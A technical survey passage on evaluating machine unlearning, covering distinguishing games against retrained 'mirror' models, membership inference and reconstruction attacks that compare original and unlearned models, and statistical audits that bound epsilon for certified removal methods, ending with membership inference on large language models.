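Brimhall and colleagues built their definition of computational unlearning for an adversary who knows almost everything. One round of their game goes as follows:

1. The challenger trains the original model $M$ on $R \cup F$. The adversary gets $M$, the whole dataset, the forget set, and the code for training and unlearning.
2. The challenger flips a coin. Depending on the result, they either apply the unlearning method to $M$ or train a new model on $R$ with fresh randomness. Brimhall and colleagues call the retrained control a *mirror model*.
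3. The adversary examines the resulting model and guesses where it came from.

The game has white-box and black-box versions, which differ in the adversary's access to the new model. A method passes if every efficient adversary's advantage is *negligible*, meaning that it eventually falls below one over any fixed power of the security parameter.

Naderloui and colleagues also ask whether a model was unlearned or retrained, but their adversary sees the outputs of only one model. Neither game tests whether the adversary can identify who was deleted. Replacing the model's parameters with random ones gives a $Q$ of 1 but fails here, because the adversary can immediately tell a useless random model from a useful mirror model.

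#### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Brimhall and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on ResNet-18 classifiers. Their adversaries used two scores: MIAScore, based on membership inference, and KLDScore, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. An adversary who knows the unlearning and retraining algorithms can run both to learn which scores are typical of each kind of model.

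Over 128 trials, the success rate was above 60% for every method, and it was 100% when the forget set was an entire class. The size of a class, 5,000 training photographs, is probably not the only reason. A model retrained without any cat photographs, for example, never learns to answer "cat", and an unlearning method has to reproduce that behaviour exactly.

The evidence is much stronger at the top of this range than at the bottom. Guessing would get 60% or more of 128 trials right about 1.4% of the time, so a single result near 60% could be luck, especially if many tests were run. If an adversary is right in all 128 trials, its true success rate is at least 97.7% with 95% confidence, which is an advantage of at least 0.95.

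One of the four methods, certified deep unlearning, failed every time at every noise level. Zhang, Dong and colleagues designed it in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) to extend certified removal to deep networks. It takes a modified Newton step toward the retrained model, then adds Gaussian noise.

This failure is consistent with the certificate, which compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has received the same noise. A mirror model has no added noise, so large noise reveals which model was unlearned. For one CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues calculated an error bound of 43.8. With that bound, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, their formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 98 in every parameter, far larger than the parameters of a normal network.

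With little noise, the unlearned model may stay too close to the original. In Zhang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment, the original model correctly classified 87.97% of the forgotten photographs, the unlearned one 87.83% and the retrained one 82.67%. An adversary who holds the original can check for this similarity directly. The certificates in that work are also very loose. Its study of the noise level uses values such as $\epsilon = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, which rule out almost nothing.

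### Why a deterministic method has to match retraining exactly

Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can achieve computational unlearning if retraining is sufficiently random. The adversary has the original model and the unlearning code, so it can run the method itself to get a model $m^*$. It answers "unlearned" if the model it receives is identical to $m^*$, and "retrained" otherwise.

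This is always right for unlearned models. It is wrong for retrained ones only when retraining happens to produce $m^*$, so

$$\text{Adv} = 1 - \Pr(A(R) = m^*).$$

The advantage is negligible only if retraining produces $m^*$ almost every time. This can happen in linear regression without added noise, which has one best solution that an exact update can find. Training a deep network starts from random parameters and almost never reaches the same final parameters twice, so the advantage is practically 1.

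The theorem also affects methods with certificates. In the main method of Guo and colleagues, all the randomness is in the vector $b$ that the developer draws before the original training, so the Newton step that removes an example is deterministic. Anyone who has the original parameters and the data can repeat that step and get the same model, whatever the $\epsilon$ of the certificate. The certificate remains valid because it describes the distribution of unlearned models for an observer who has not seen the original.

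SISA fails a similar check, although it satisfies the definition of exact unlearning. With 20 shards, deleting one example leaves 19 of the 20 component models unchanged. A mirror model has 20 new components, so an adversary with the original can easily tell the two apart. The adversary can also tell them apart if a developer retrains from scratch with a publicly known random seed.

SISA and retraining with a known seed both fail this test, but neither leaves any trace of the forgotten example in the new model. Failing the test therefore does not show that a method exposes anyone's data. A method can also use randomness and still fail, as certified deep unlearning does.

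### Differential privacy and useless models

A developer could try to pass the black-box game with differential privacy. Training the model privately and then leaving it unchanged doesn't work, because an adversary with the original can see that nothing has changed. Brimhall and colleagues therefore consider privacy at inference, where the developer adds fresh noise to each answer. If the noise hides the influence of every training example, the developer can handle a deletion request without changing the model.

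An unlearning method that never changes the model can provably achieve computational unlearning, but only if the model is practically useless. Suppose a request covers the entire dataset. The mirror model has then learned from no data, and the developer's model must give answers indistinguishable from the mirror model's. An adversary can ask both models to classify examples whose labels it knows, and it wins if the developer's model is noticeably more accurate. Since the method leaves the developer's model unchanged, that model must have been about as inaccurate as an untrained one even before the request.

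The result assumes that the privacy comes only from noise at inference, that the adversary may ask any polynomial number of questions, and that the forget set may be the whole dataset. If the number of questions and the size of the forget set are limited, the loss of accuracy can be much smaller. Suppose the hospital's classifier has ten equally common classes, deletion requests cover at most 100 of the 10,000 scans, and an adversary may ask only one question. Limiting the advantage to 0.01 requires $\epsilon = 0.02$ for 100 scans. For all 10,000 scans, $\epsilon$ is then 2, which still permits an accuracy of up to $0.1 \times e^2$, or 74%.

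The number of questions is the harder constraint. If 1,000 answers share the same budget equally and their privacy losses simply add up, the limit on accuracy falls to 10.02%. More precise accounting raises it only to about 11%. The theorem does not apply to methods that change the model, and ordinary retraining passes the game with no loss of accuracy.

#### Computational unlearning and certified removal

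A certificate with a fixed positive $\epsilon$ cannot guarantee a negligible advantage. Suppose a method retrains perfectly but sets one spare bit to 1 with probability 0.525, while ordinary retraining sets it to 1 with probability 0.475. The probabilities differ by a factor of about 1.105, so the method qualifies for a certificate with $\epsilon$ of about 0.1. The adversary's advantage is 0.05 however large the security parameter becomes. To guarantee a negligible advantage, both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ must shrink to negligible values.

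Computational unlearning does not imply certified removal either. The earlier method that retrains the model and stores an encrypted list of the forgotten scans in it fails certified removal, but it can pass this game if ordinary training sets the same bits of the model at random. If the cipher is secure, no efficient adversary can then tell the encrypted list from a mirror model's random bits.

### What a comparison of the two models reveals

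Someone who doesn't know the forget set may try to discover it by comparing the original and unlearned models. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed a membership inference attack for this. The attacker submits a record to both models and combines their predicted probabilities by concatenating or subtracting them. A classifier trained on pairs of shadow models then predicts whether the record was deleted or never used.

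They tested the attack mainly against full retraining after the deletion of one record. The table compares its AUC with that of ordinary membership inference on the original model alone, where 0.5 is random guessing:

| Data and model | Original model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Census income, decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Location check-ins in New York, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
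| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The decision tree's accuracy was only about two percentage points higher on its training data than on new data, so it had hardly overfitted. An attacker with only the original model could do no better than guess. Deleting the record exposed it by changing the model's output for that record more than for others. The MNIST result shows that this does not always happen.

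An AUC of 0.882 implies that some cutoff has an advantage of at least $1 - \sqrt{2(1 - 0.882)}$, or about 0.51. If an evaluator let the adversary in the forgotten-or-unseen game see both models, retraining itself could score a $Q$ of about 0.49 or less. The proof that retraining scores 1 fails in that game because swapping the forget and test sets changes the original model, which trained on the forget set, even though it leaves the retrained model's distribution unchanged.

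Deleting records in batches weakens the attack. For one logistic regression model, the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when the developer deleted 0.2% of the training data at once. The attack was also weaker against SISA than against full retraining, presumably because averaging several component models dilutes the effect of one record. SISA can therefore protect people whose records are deleted better than full retraining does, even if it fails computational unlearning.

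Publishing only the most probable class and its probability barely weakened the attack. Publishing the class alone reduced the attack's AUC to between 0.45 and 0.55, though Chen, Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct probabilities from labels. Differentially private training with $\epsilon = 4.64$ reduced the AUC to about 0.52 or less.

#### Reconstructing the deleted record

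With the parameters of both models, an attacker may be able to recover the record itself. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show this for linear regression with full retraining. Let $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$ be the parameters before and after the deletion of a record with features $x$ and outcome $y$. Let $C = X^\top X + \lambda I$, where $X$ contains the features of all the original records and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularization. The two models satisfy

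$$C\beta^+ = X^\top Y, \qquad (C - xx^\top)\beta^- = X^\top Y - xy,$$

where $Y$ lists all the outcomes. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = (y - x^\top\beta^-)\,x.$$

The right-hand side is the deleted record's features multiplied by a single number, the retrained model's error on that record. Most regressions include a constant feature equal to 1, so one entry of the right-hand side is the error itself, and the attacker can divide by it to recover the other features.

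Suppose a regression without regularization has four records with features −1, 0, 1 and 4 and outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 9. The developer deletes the last one. The intercept and slope change from (8/7, 13/7) to (1, 1), a difference of (1/7, 6/7). Multiplying by

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 18 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives (4, 16). Dividing by the first entry gives (1, 4), so the deleted feature was 4. The retrained model predicts 5 for it and its error is 4, so the outcome was 9.

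A real attacker does not know $C$, but Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public data with the same distribution. On census income data, their reconstructions were nearly perfect, while membership inference on a single model of this kind was close to guessing, even with 64 shadow models. They also reconstructed recognisable CIFAR-10 photographs from simple classifiers, though these were only 40% to 50% accurate. The attack is less exact for models other than linear regression because it has to approximate the update.

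If the developer deletes several records at once, the right-hand side of the equation becomes a weighted sum of their features, which makes each record's features harder to separate out. A record that the retrained model predicts perfectly has an error of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum.

#### Language models

*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on language models that developers retrain without certain passages. The developers repeat only the fine-tuning, not the original training on general text. The attacker knows the first half of a removed passage and tries to recover the second. At each step, the attack looks only at words that are reasonably likely under the original model, and favours those that are more probable under it than under the retrained model.

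Before unlearning, the small model Phi-1.5 exactly reproduced the second half of 10.1% of news and book passages, and afterward 0.4%. An attacker with both the original and the retrained version could extract 22.4%, more than twice as much as from the original alone. For the larger Llama 2 7B, the original alone gave 38.4% and the combination 43.8%, so most of the leakage came from the original model, which later unlearning cannot withdraw.

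#### Data that stay in the model

Comparing the original and unlearned models can also expose people who did not request deletion. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) shows that access to both models strengthens inference about retained data, and points out that people who request deletion often have this access. In earlier experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues with one deleted record, the effect on retained records was small, with AUCs below 0.6.

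### Choosing the observer's access

An evaluator should first find out whether the original model ever left the developer, and in what form. If the hospital removed the scans before giving anyone outside access, a score based only on the unlearned model measures what outsiders can learn. Staff, contractors and anyone with a backup may still be able to compare the original and unlearned models.

If outsiders could query the original model, they may have saved its answers. They can compare the two versions only on inputs they submitted before the deletion, so the hospital can use its query logs to identify which scans are at risk. If the hospital released the parameters, the evaluator should assume that copies still exist and that anyone who has one can submit any input to both versions. The evaluation should then include attacks on the parameters, such as reconstruction.

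In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2022) exclude these comparisons from their threat model, arguing that the right to be forgotten does not cover attacks that rely on information published before the request. This is a reasonable limit on what a developer can undo, but it doesn't settle what the developer should release next. The original decision tree gave attackers almost no information about membership, and the leak appeared only when they could also query the model released after the deletion.

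Sometimes an observer can infer deleted data without seeing the original model. Chourasia and Shah give the example of a "model" that publishes the sum of its records. The database is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record requests deletion, and otherwise everyone else does. The first database sums to −1, so only the 2 remains, and the second sums to 1, so only the −2 remains. An observer who knows this rule can infer from the new sum alone whether the deleted records included −1 or 1, even though the deletion was exact. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) likewise finds that some methods with perfect guarantees for requests made in advance fail when requests depend on published models. An evaluator should therefore ask whether people requested deletion because of something the original model revealed.

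When observers may have the original model, the evaluator should run the same comparison attack on a retrained model. If the attack has an advantage of 0.55 against the unlearning method and 0.50 against retraining, only the difference of 0.05 is evidence that the method is worse than retraining. An advantage of 0.50 is still a risk to the patients whose records were deleted, and the hospital can reduce that risk by deleting records in batches, publishing only labels, or training with differential privacy.

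## Testing a certified claim by attack

A certificate can fail in practice even if its proof is correct. The code may contain a bug, or the model may not satisfy one of the proof's assumptions. An *audit* tests for such failures by using attacks to prove a lower bound on $\epsilon$. If a developer claims $\epsilon = 1$ and an audit proves that $\epsilon$ is at least 3, the claim is false. If the audit proves only that $\epsilon$ is at least 0.5, the claim may be true or false.

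### From error rates to a lower bound on epsilon

Suppose an attack labels models "unlearned" or "retrained", with a false alarm rate $\alpha$ on retrained models and a miss rate $\beta$ on unlearned ones. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that a differential privacy guarantee is equivalent to limits on these two rates for every possible test. Certified removal sets the same limits, which are those of its trade-off curve. Solving them for $\epsilon$ gives

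$$\epsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{1 - \delta - \beta}{\alpha},\; \ln\frac{1 - \delta - \alpha}{\beta}\right\}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.40$ and $\delta = 0$, the two logarithms are about 2.5 and 0.9, so $\epsilon$ is at least about 2.5.

That calculation needs the attack's true error rates, but an evaluator has only error counts from a limited number of models. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) therefore uses Clopper–Pearson limits. The 97.5% upper limit on an error rate is the highest rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would occur at least 2.5% of the time. If the attack makes 10 false alarms on 200 retrained models and 80 misses on 200 unlearned ones, the upper limits are about 0.09 and 0.47. The proved bound is then $\ln(0.53/0.09)$, or about 1.8, instead of the 2.5 given by the observed rates.

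Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) explains that this percentage describes the auditing procedure. In at least 95% of audits, the bound will not exceed the true $\epsilon$. The percentage is not the probability that a particular method's $\epsilon$ is above the bound.

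### How the number of runs limits the result

Even a perfect attack can prove only a limited $\epsilon$. If it makes no errors on $n$ unlearned and $n$ retrained models, the 97.5% upper limit on each error rate is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$. At $\delta = 0$, this gives:

| Runs per side, no errors | Upper limit on each error rate | Proved lower bound on $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.522 | none |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.8 |
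| 100 | 0.036 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0037 | 5.6 |

With five perfect runs per side, the true error rates could both be above one half, so the attack may be no better than guessing. With more runs, the lower bound on $\epsilon$ grows only with the logarithm of their number, so ten times as many runs add about 2.3. Proving that $\epsilon$ is at least 10 would take about 81,000 perfect runs per side. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that 500 perfect trials can prove a lower bound of at most 4.54 at 99% confidence.

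Suppose an attack rarely answers "unlearned", giving that label to 11 of 1,000 unlearned models and 1 of 1,000 retrained ones. The ratio of 11 suggests an $\epsilon$ of 2.4, but the confidence limits on the two rates overlap slightly, so the proved lower bound on $\epsilon$ is zero. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) shows that counts of 11 and 1 give a lower bound of zero at $\delta = 0$ however many models are tested. The evaluator needs more observations of the rare answer.

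Other interval methods can give tighter lower bounds from the same runs. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes one that bounds the ratio of the two rates directly, and a Bayesian one that gives a much tighter bound. It warns that comparing the two may be slightly unfair, because the Bayesian interval describes uncertainty in a different way.

As when measuring the advantage, the evaluator must choose the attack on one group of models and score it on new ones. Modi and colleagues find that many published audits use the same models for both steps. In their experiments with differentially private training, using new models often made the bounds 3 to 10 times smaller.

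### The 2023 unlearning competition

The NeurIPS unlearning competition used the error-rate formula to rank methods. The 1,121 teams started with a model trained to estimate age from photographs and had to make it forget some of the people in its training data. For each forgotten photograph, Triantafillou and colleagues compared the log-odds scores of 512 unlearned models with those of 512 retrained ones. They tried many attacks with one or two cutoffs, calculated an $\epsilon$ for each, and kept the largest. A photograph's contribution to the forgetting score halved for every 0.5 increase in its $\epsilon$.

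These values are useful for ranking but are not proved bounds. The organisers chose and scored the cutoffs on the same models and did not use confidence limits. When an attack made no errors, they set $\epsilon$ to infinity, whereas 97.5% limits for 512 independent models per side would support an $\epsilon$ of only 4.9. The models were not independent, since all 512 unlearned ones came from a single original model. The organisers later repeated the evaluation with separately trained originals. The ranking was stable across their more careful set-ups, although the first set-up had underestimated one of the leading methods.

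### An auditor that guesses many batches at once

Sarmasarkar and colleagues published an auditor in July 2026 that can prove much larger values of $\epsilon$ from a few runs. It does so by asking which of many batches of data a model has forgotten. Their auditor knows the training and unlearning algorithms, the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data. It can query the unlearned model but not read its parameters. One audit works as follows:

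1. Set aside a pool of examples that the model may have to forget, and divide it into $m$ batches.
2. Secretly choose half of the batches at random. Train on the retain set and the chosen batches, then unlearn the chosen batches. The model never sees the others.
3. Query the unlearned model. Label $r/2$ batches "forgotten" and $r/2$ "never seen", and abstain on the rest.
4. Count the correct labels. This is the *overlap score*, which averages $r/2$ for random guessing.
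5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in $L$ independent runs, average the scores and convert the average into a lower bound on $\epsilon$.

Suppose there are six batches and the model has forgotten batches 1, 2 and 3. An auditor with $r = 4$ labels batches 1 and 4 "forgotten", labels 5 and 6 "never seen", and abstains on 2 and 3. Three of its four labels are correct, so the overlap score is 3.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues guess in two ways, both based on likelihood ratios. When there are many batches, they compare likelihoods for each example, as U-LiRA does, and add up the evidence within each batch. When there are few, they fit distributions for every possible choice of batches and pick the one that makes the observed scores most likely. The second approach can use patterns across several batches, but it requires separate training runs for each possible choice. In both cases, they fit the distributions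 on different runs from those used for the overlap score.

#### From epsilon to two epsilon

The unlearned model is within $\epsilon$ of the same reference model whichever batches the auditor chooses, so switching from one choice of batches to another can change the probability of any guess by a factor of at most $e^{2\epsilon}$. The auditor never has to train the reference model, because only the proof uses it.

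Let $M$ be the number of possible choices, which is 20 for six batches. Suppose the auditor names one complete choice, and names it with probability $p$ when it is correct. It must then name it with probability at least $e^{-2\epsilon}p$ under each of the other $M - 1$ choices. All choices were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the named choice is correct is at most

$$\frac{p}{p + (M-1)e^{-2\epsilon}p} = \frac{e^{2\epsilon}}{e^{2\epsilon} + M - 1}.$$

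For six batches, this limit is 5% at $\epsilon = 0$ and 28% at $\epsilon = 1$. For partly correct guesses, Sarmasarkar and colleagues multiply the limit by the number of choices with the same overlap score. They then bound the probability of the observed average over $L$ runs, find the largest value of $2\epsilon$ that they can reject with 95% confidence, and halve it.

The method builds on an audit of differential privacy by Steinke and colleagues that needs only one training run. They flip a separate coin for each of many examples to decide whether to include it in training. The auditor then guesses which examples were included and can abstain on any of them. At $\delta = 0$, each guess is right with probability at most $e^\epsilon/(e^\epsilon + 1)$. Their white-box audit of a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a lower bound of 1.8 on $\epsilon$, compared with a theoretical upper bound of 4.

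By their formula, 100 correct guesses out of 100 prove an $\epsilon$ of about 3.5. In the unlearning audit, labelling 100 batches perfectly in a single run proves about 32. The results differ because a differential privacy guarantee weakens as more examples differ, while an unlearning certificate has one $\epsilon$ for the entire forget set.

#### Why the audit assumes delta is zero

This derivation works well only for $\delta = 0$. When $\delta$ is positive, the step between two unlearned models turns it into $(1 + e^\epsilon)\delta$, which is about 22,000 times as large at $\epsilon = 10$. The bound also gains a term that multiplies $\delta$ by the number of possible guesses. With 4,500 batches and 3,000 guesses, that number has more than 1,900 digits, so even $\delta = 10^{-10}$ makes the bound useless.

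However, the certified methods that Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested on deep networks use Gaussian noise, and their guarantees hold only with a positive $\delta$, so a bound above the claimed $\epsilon$ would not strictly contradict them. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an algorithm whose $\epsilon$ is at least some value at $\delta = 0$ could still satisfy a guarantee with half that $\epsilon$ and a very small positive $\delta$. A large bound is still a good reason to check the code and the proof's assumptions.

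### Results on photographs and Shakespeare

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested image classifiers that were about 55% accurate on CIFAR-100. They used a pool of 4,500 photographs, chosen either at random or mostly from classes missing from the retain set. They also tested a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Its pool was text from 33 roles, and the text was divided into 400 batches.

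For methods without a valid guarantee, each photograph was its own batch and the auditor labelled 3,000 of the 4,500. For Shakespeare, it labelled 100 of the 400 batches. Each audit used ten runs, plus 50 to fit the distributions. These are the lower bounds on $\epsilon$:

| Method | CIFAR-100, random pool | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
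| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Interleaved ascent and descent | about 100 | 0 | 13.2 |

The interleaved method alternates between raising the error on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. The table gives its results with one retain step before each forget step; with four, its bound for separate classes rose from 0 to 66. On Shakespeare, a larger weight on the forget steps and a longer interleaving phase together reduced the bound from 13.2 to 0.2. The same method can therefore pass or fail depending on its settings and on which examples it has to forget.

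#### What an epsilon of 142.5 means

By the audit's formula, a factor of $e^{142.5}$ corresponds to labelling only about 71% of the 3,000 photographs correctly. Under a guarantee for single examples, the same accuracy would imply an $\epsilon$ of only about 0.9. The audit shows that the method is very far from meeting a guarantee for the whole forget set, but not that an attacker can identify any particular photograph with near certainty.

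Certified deep unlearning, the Hessian-based method, also failed every comparison with mirror models. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe its certificate as requiring a convex loss, and they attribute its bound of 142.5 to its use on a non-convex network. The bound also depends on the amount of noise. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each parameter, whereas the designers' formula gave about 98 for a CIFAR-10 network. Increasing the noise to 0.01 reduced the audit's bound to 0.2 but lowered test accuracy from 51% to 19%.

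#### Certified methods

*Model clipping* repeatedly shrinks the parameters and adds noise, with training steps on the retain set in between, and then fine-tunes without noise. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited it with six batches of 750 photographs and 100 runs. The audit's bound was approximately zero for every target $\epsilon$, including 100,000.

They also audited *rewind-to-delete*, which returns to a saved copy of the model from earlier in training, continues training on the retain set and adds noise. Its bounds were small but larger than those for model clipping. However, the method's proof requires every training step to use the full dataset, and the base model trained this way was only about 4% accurate. An audit can easily give a low bound for a classifier that has learned so little.

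### Convex problems

To find out how much of the gap comes from the auditor, Sarmasarkar and colleagues studied convex problems, which are easier to analyse. They placed the forgotten data where it would move the model as much as possible, then attacked the parameters to distinguish a model that had unlearned this data from one that had received an empty forget set. This tests the guarantee directly, so it needs no factor of two, and it allows a positive $\delta$.

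*Output perturbation* shortens the parameter vector if necessary and adds Gaussian noise. *Perturbed Newton*, a method by Sekhari and colleagues, takes a Newton step before adding noise. The error-rate formula with Clopper–Pearson limits gave these bounds:

| Claimed $\epsilon$ | Bound for output perturbation | Bound for Perturbed Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 10.20 | 2.33 |
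| 800 | not tested | 10.20 |

For output perturbation, the bound was about a fifth to two-fifths of the claim for every tested value from 0.5 to 20. The 10.20 in the last two rows is a limit of the test. The formula for a perfect attack gives almost exactly this value for 100,000 samples per side, so the true $\epsilon$ may be higher.

The researchers trained 50 models of each kind, fitted normal distributions to the parameters and drew the samples from those distributions. This let them use so many samples without training a new model for each. The method is reasonable here because the final randomness is Gaussian noise, but the confidence limits do not cover errors in the fit. The method would be hard to justify for a deep network, whose parameters may follow a much more complicated distribution.

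Perturbed Newton's bounds are lower partly because its certificate is loose. The method adds enough noise to hide the largest distance the proof allows between the unlearned and retrained parameters. In the audited problem, the actual distance was about a fifth of that maximum. In a second problem, with a logistic loss, it was at most 0.003% of the maximum, and the audit's bound was zero.

### What a bound near zero means

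An audit's bound can be near zero because unlearning worked well, because the certificate is much looser than necessary, or because the auditor is weak. The logistic problem shows that a certificate can be so loose that the noise hides almost any real difference. For model clipping, some evidence supports each of the other two explanations.

At a target $\epsilon$ of 1, model clipping shrinks the parameter vector to a length of at most 0.2 and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each parameter. The classifier has roughly 270,000 parameters, so a typical noise vector has a length of about 52. The noise is so much larger than the clipped parameters that, as expected, the model's answers no longer reveal which photographs it trained on.

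The test at a target of 100,000 is evidence that the auditor is weak. The certificate requires 4,041 noisy steps at that target, but the audit already gave a bound of zero after the first one. The zero therefore does not show whether the remaining steps were necessary or sufficient for the guarantee. The audit used only the model's answers, while the certificate also covers an adversary who reads the parameters.

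The number of batches also has a large effect on the bound. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited gradient ascent, the highest bound was 90 with 4,500 batches and 1.3 with nine. Some of the contrast between certified and heuristic methods may therefore come from using six batches for the certified methods and thousands for the heuristic ones. The researchers used few batches for the certified methods because the noise left too little evidence in each small batch, but this also limited how large the bound could be.

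#### The largest bound that six batches could give

Suppose the auditor had labelled all six batches correctly in all 100 runs. The probability of this is at most the limit for one run, raised to the power of 100. Setting it to 5% gives

$$\left(\frac{e^{2\epsilon}}{e^{2\epsilon} + 19}\right)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad e^{2\epsilon} \approx 625, \qquad \epsilon \approx 3.2.$$

This audit could not have produced a result above 3.2. Of the three targets for which the paper lists results (1, 10 and 100,000), it could therefore have contradicted only the first, even if the method had removed nothing. The paper also gives a maximum of 4.00 for ten perfect runs with six batches, but this matches the formula before the division by two. After the division, the maximum for ten runs is 2.0.

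Even a claim of $\epsilon = 1$ would have been difficult to disprove. The audit's formula would have required an average of about 5.4 correct labels out of 6, where random guessing gives 3. This threshold is high partly because of how the formula was proved. At $\epsilon = 1$, the auditor can name the complete choice correctly in at most 28% of runs, and any other choice has at most four correct labels, so the long-run average cannot exceed $0.28 \times 6 + 0.72 \times 4$, or about 4.6. An average of 5.0 over many runs would be strong evidence against the claim, but with 100 runs the published formula would not reject the claim.

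Using more batches slowly raises the maximum $\epsilon$ the audit can prove, but quickly raises the number of runs it needs. Ten batches have 252 possible choices, so 100 perfect runs would prove an $\epsilon$ of about 4.5. Fitting the distributions with 50 runs per choice would require 12,600 runs before the audit could begin. At the 45 minutes or more per run that Sarmasarkar and colleagues report, this would take over a year on one of their GPUs.

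A stronger attack could help more. Jagielski and colleagues obtained bounds about ten times as large as those from earlier methods by designing training examples whose influence was easy to detect. The audits of deep networks for unlearning used ordinary photographs and text. But better attacks may not settle the question either. Modi and colleagues modified differentially private training to drop unusual examples as it runs. The proved $\epsilon$ stayed the same, while a broad set of existing audits gave bounds close to zero. They conclude that either the true $\epsilon$ is lower than the theory can show, or the audits are missing something.

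An evaluator can test whether an audit can detect failure by running it on models that have unlearned nothing. If six batches give a bound of 2.5 for those models and zero for certified ones, the zero is evidence that unlearning removed something. If both bounds are zero, the audit gives no evidence about whether the certificate is true.

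## Judging unlearning when the model is too large to retrain

Attacking a model that has unlearned nothing is especially important for large language models, because many membership attacks barely work on them even before unlearning. The evaluator also usually has no retrained model for comparison, and few or no shadow models.

### What the evaluator has to do without

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers consider membership inference unsuitable for these models, since it typically requires training many shadow models. Retraining takes just as much compute. The game behind $Q$ can be played without a retrained model, because its adversary only compares forgotten examples with unseen ones. A developer can prepare for this comparison with little effort by holding out a random sample of documents before training. With 1,000 forgotten and 1,000 held-out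 documents, chance differences between the groups add a standard error of at most about 0.022 to a fixed attack's advantage.

Text written after the model's training data ended is a risky substitute for such a sample, because an attack may only be separating old text from new, and it could "succeed" against a retrained model too. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, attribute earlier reports of strong attacks on language models to this kind of mismatch.

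The forget set can be hard to define, because people may want a model to forget a person or a book that thousands of documents may mention. Text also repeats across documents. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in unseen computer code. Removing one document can therefore leave much of its content in the training data.

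### When doing nothing scores above 0.9

Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. On the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, no attack had an AUC above 0.56 on the Pile as a whole. They attribute this to the huge amount of training data, which the model saw only about once, and to the overlap between seen and unseen text.

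These attacks used no purpose-built shadow models, so they might have been too weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this by training more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with up to a billion parameters. They attacked these models with LiRA, using 128 shadow models per attack.

The table gives approximate advantages calculated from some of the results in both studies, assuming that the scores of seen and unseen texts follow normal distributions with equal spread. The last column is the $Q$ an evaluator would report for a developer who did nothing.

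| Model | Attack | AUC | Advantage | Reported $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | Compare with slightly altered texts | 0.511 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | Compare with another language model | 0.558 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 type, 85 million | LiRA | 0.699 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 type, 1 billion | LiRA | 0.553 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 type, 140 million, first of ten passes | LiRA | 0.573 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
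| Same model after ten passes | LiRA | 0.797 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

None of these models had unlearned anything. In the last two rows, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.56 only because the model was trained for nine more passes over its data.

Testing a smaller model is not a reliable substitute for testing the large one. When the amount of training data grew in proportion to model size, the AUC did not change steadily with size. It was 0.689 at 302 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.654 at 604 million.

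The problem extends beyond language models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that measures against overfitting remove much of LiRA's advantage without making the model less useful.

A membership attack also doesn't measure whether a model can reproduce a text. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data were training data, but an attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them. The study found no correlation between membership risk and extraction risk, so an evaluator has to test for extraction separately.

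### Stronger evidence from fine-tuned models

Membership attacks work much better on text from fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished language model to a task. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset many times, and it takes little enough compute that an evaluator can train shadow models.

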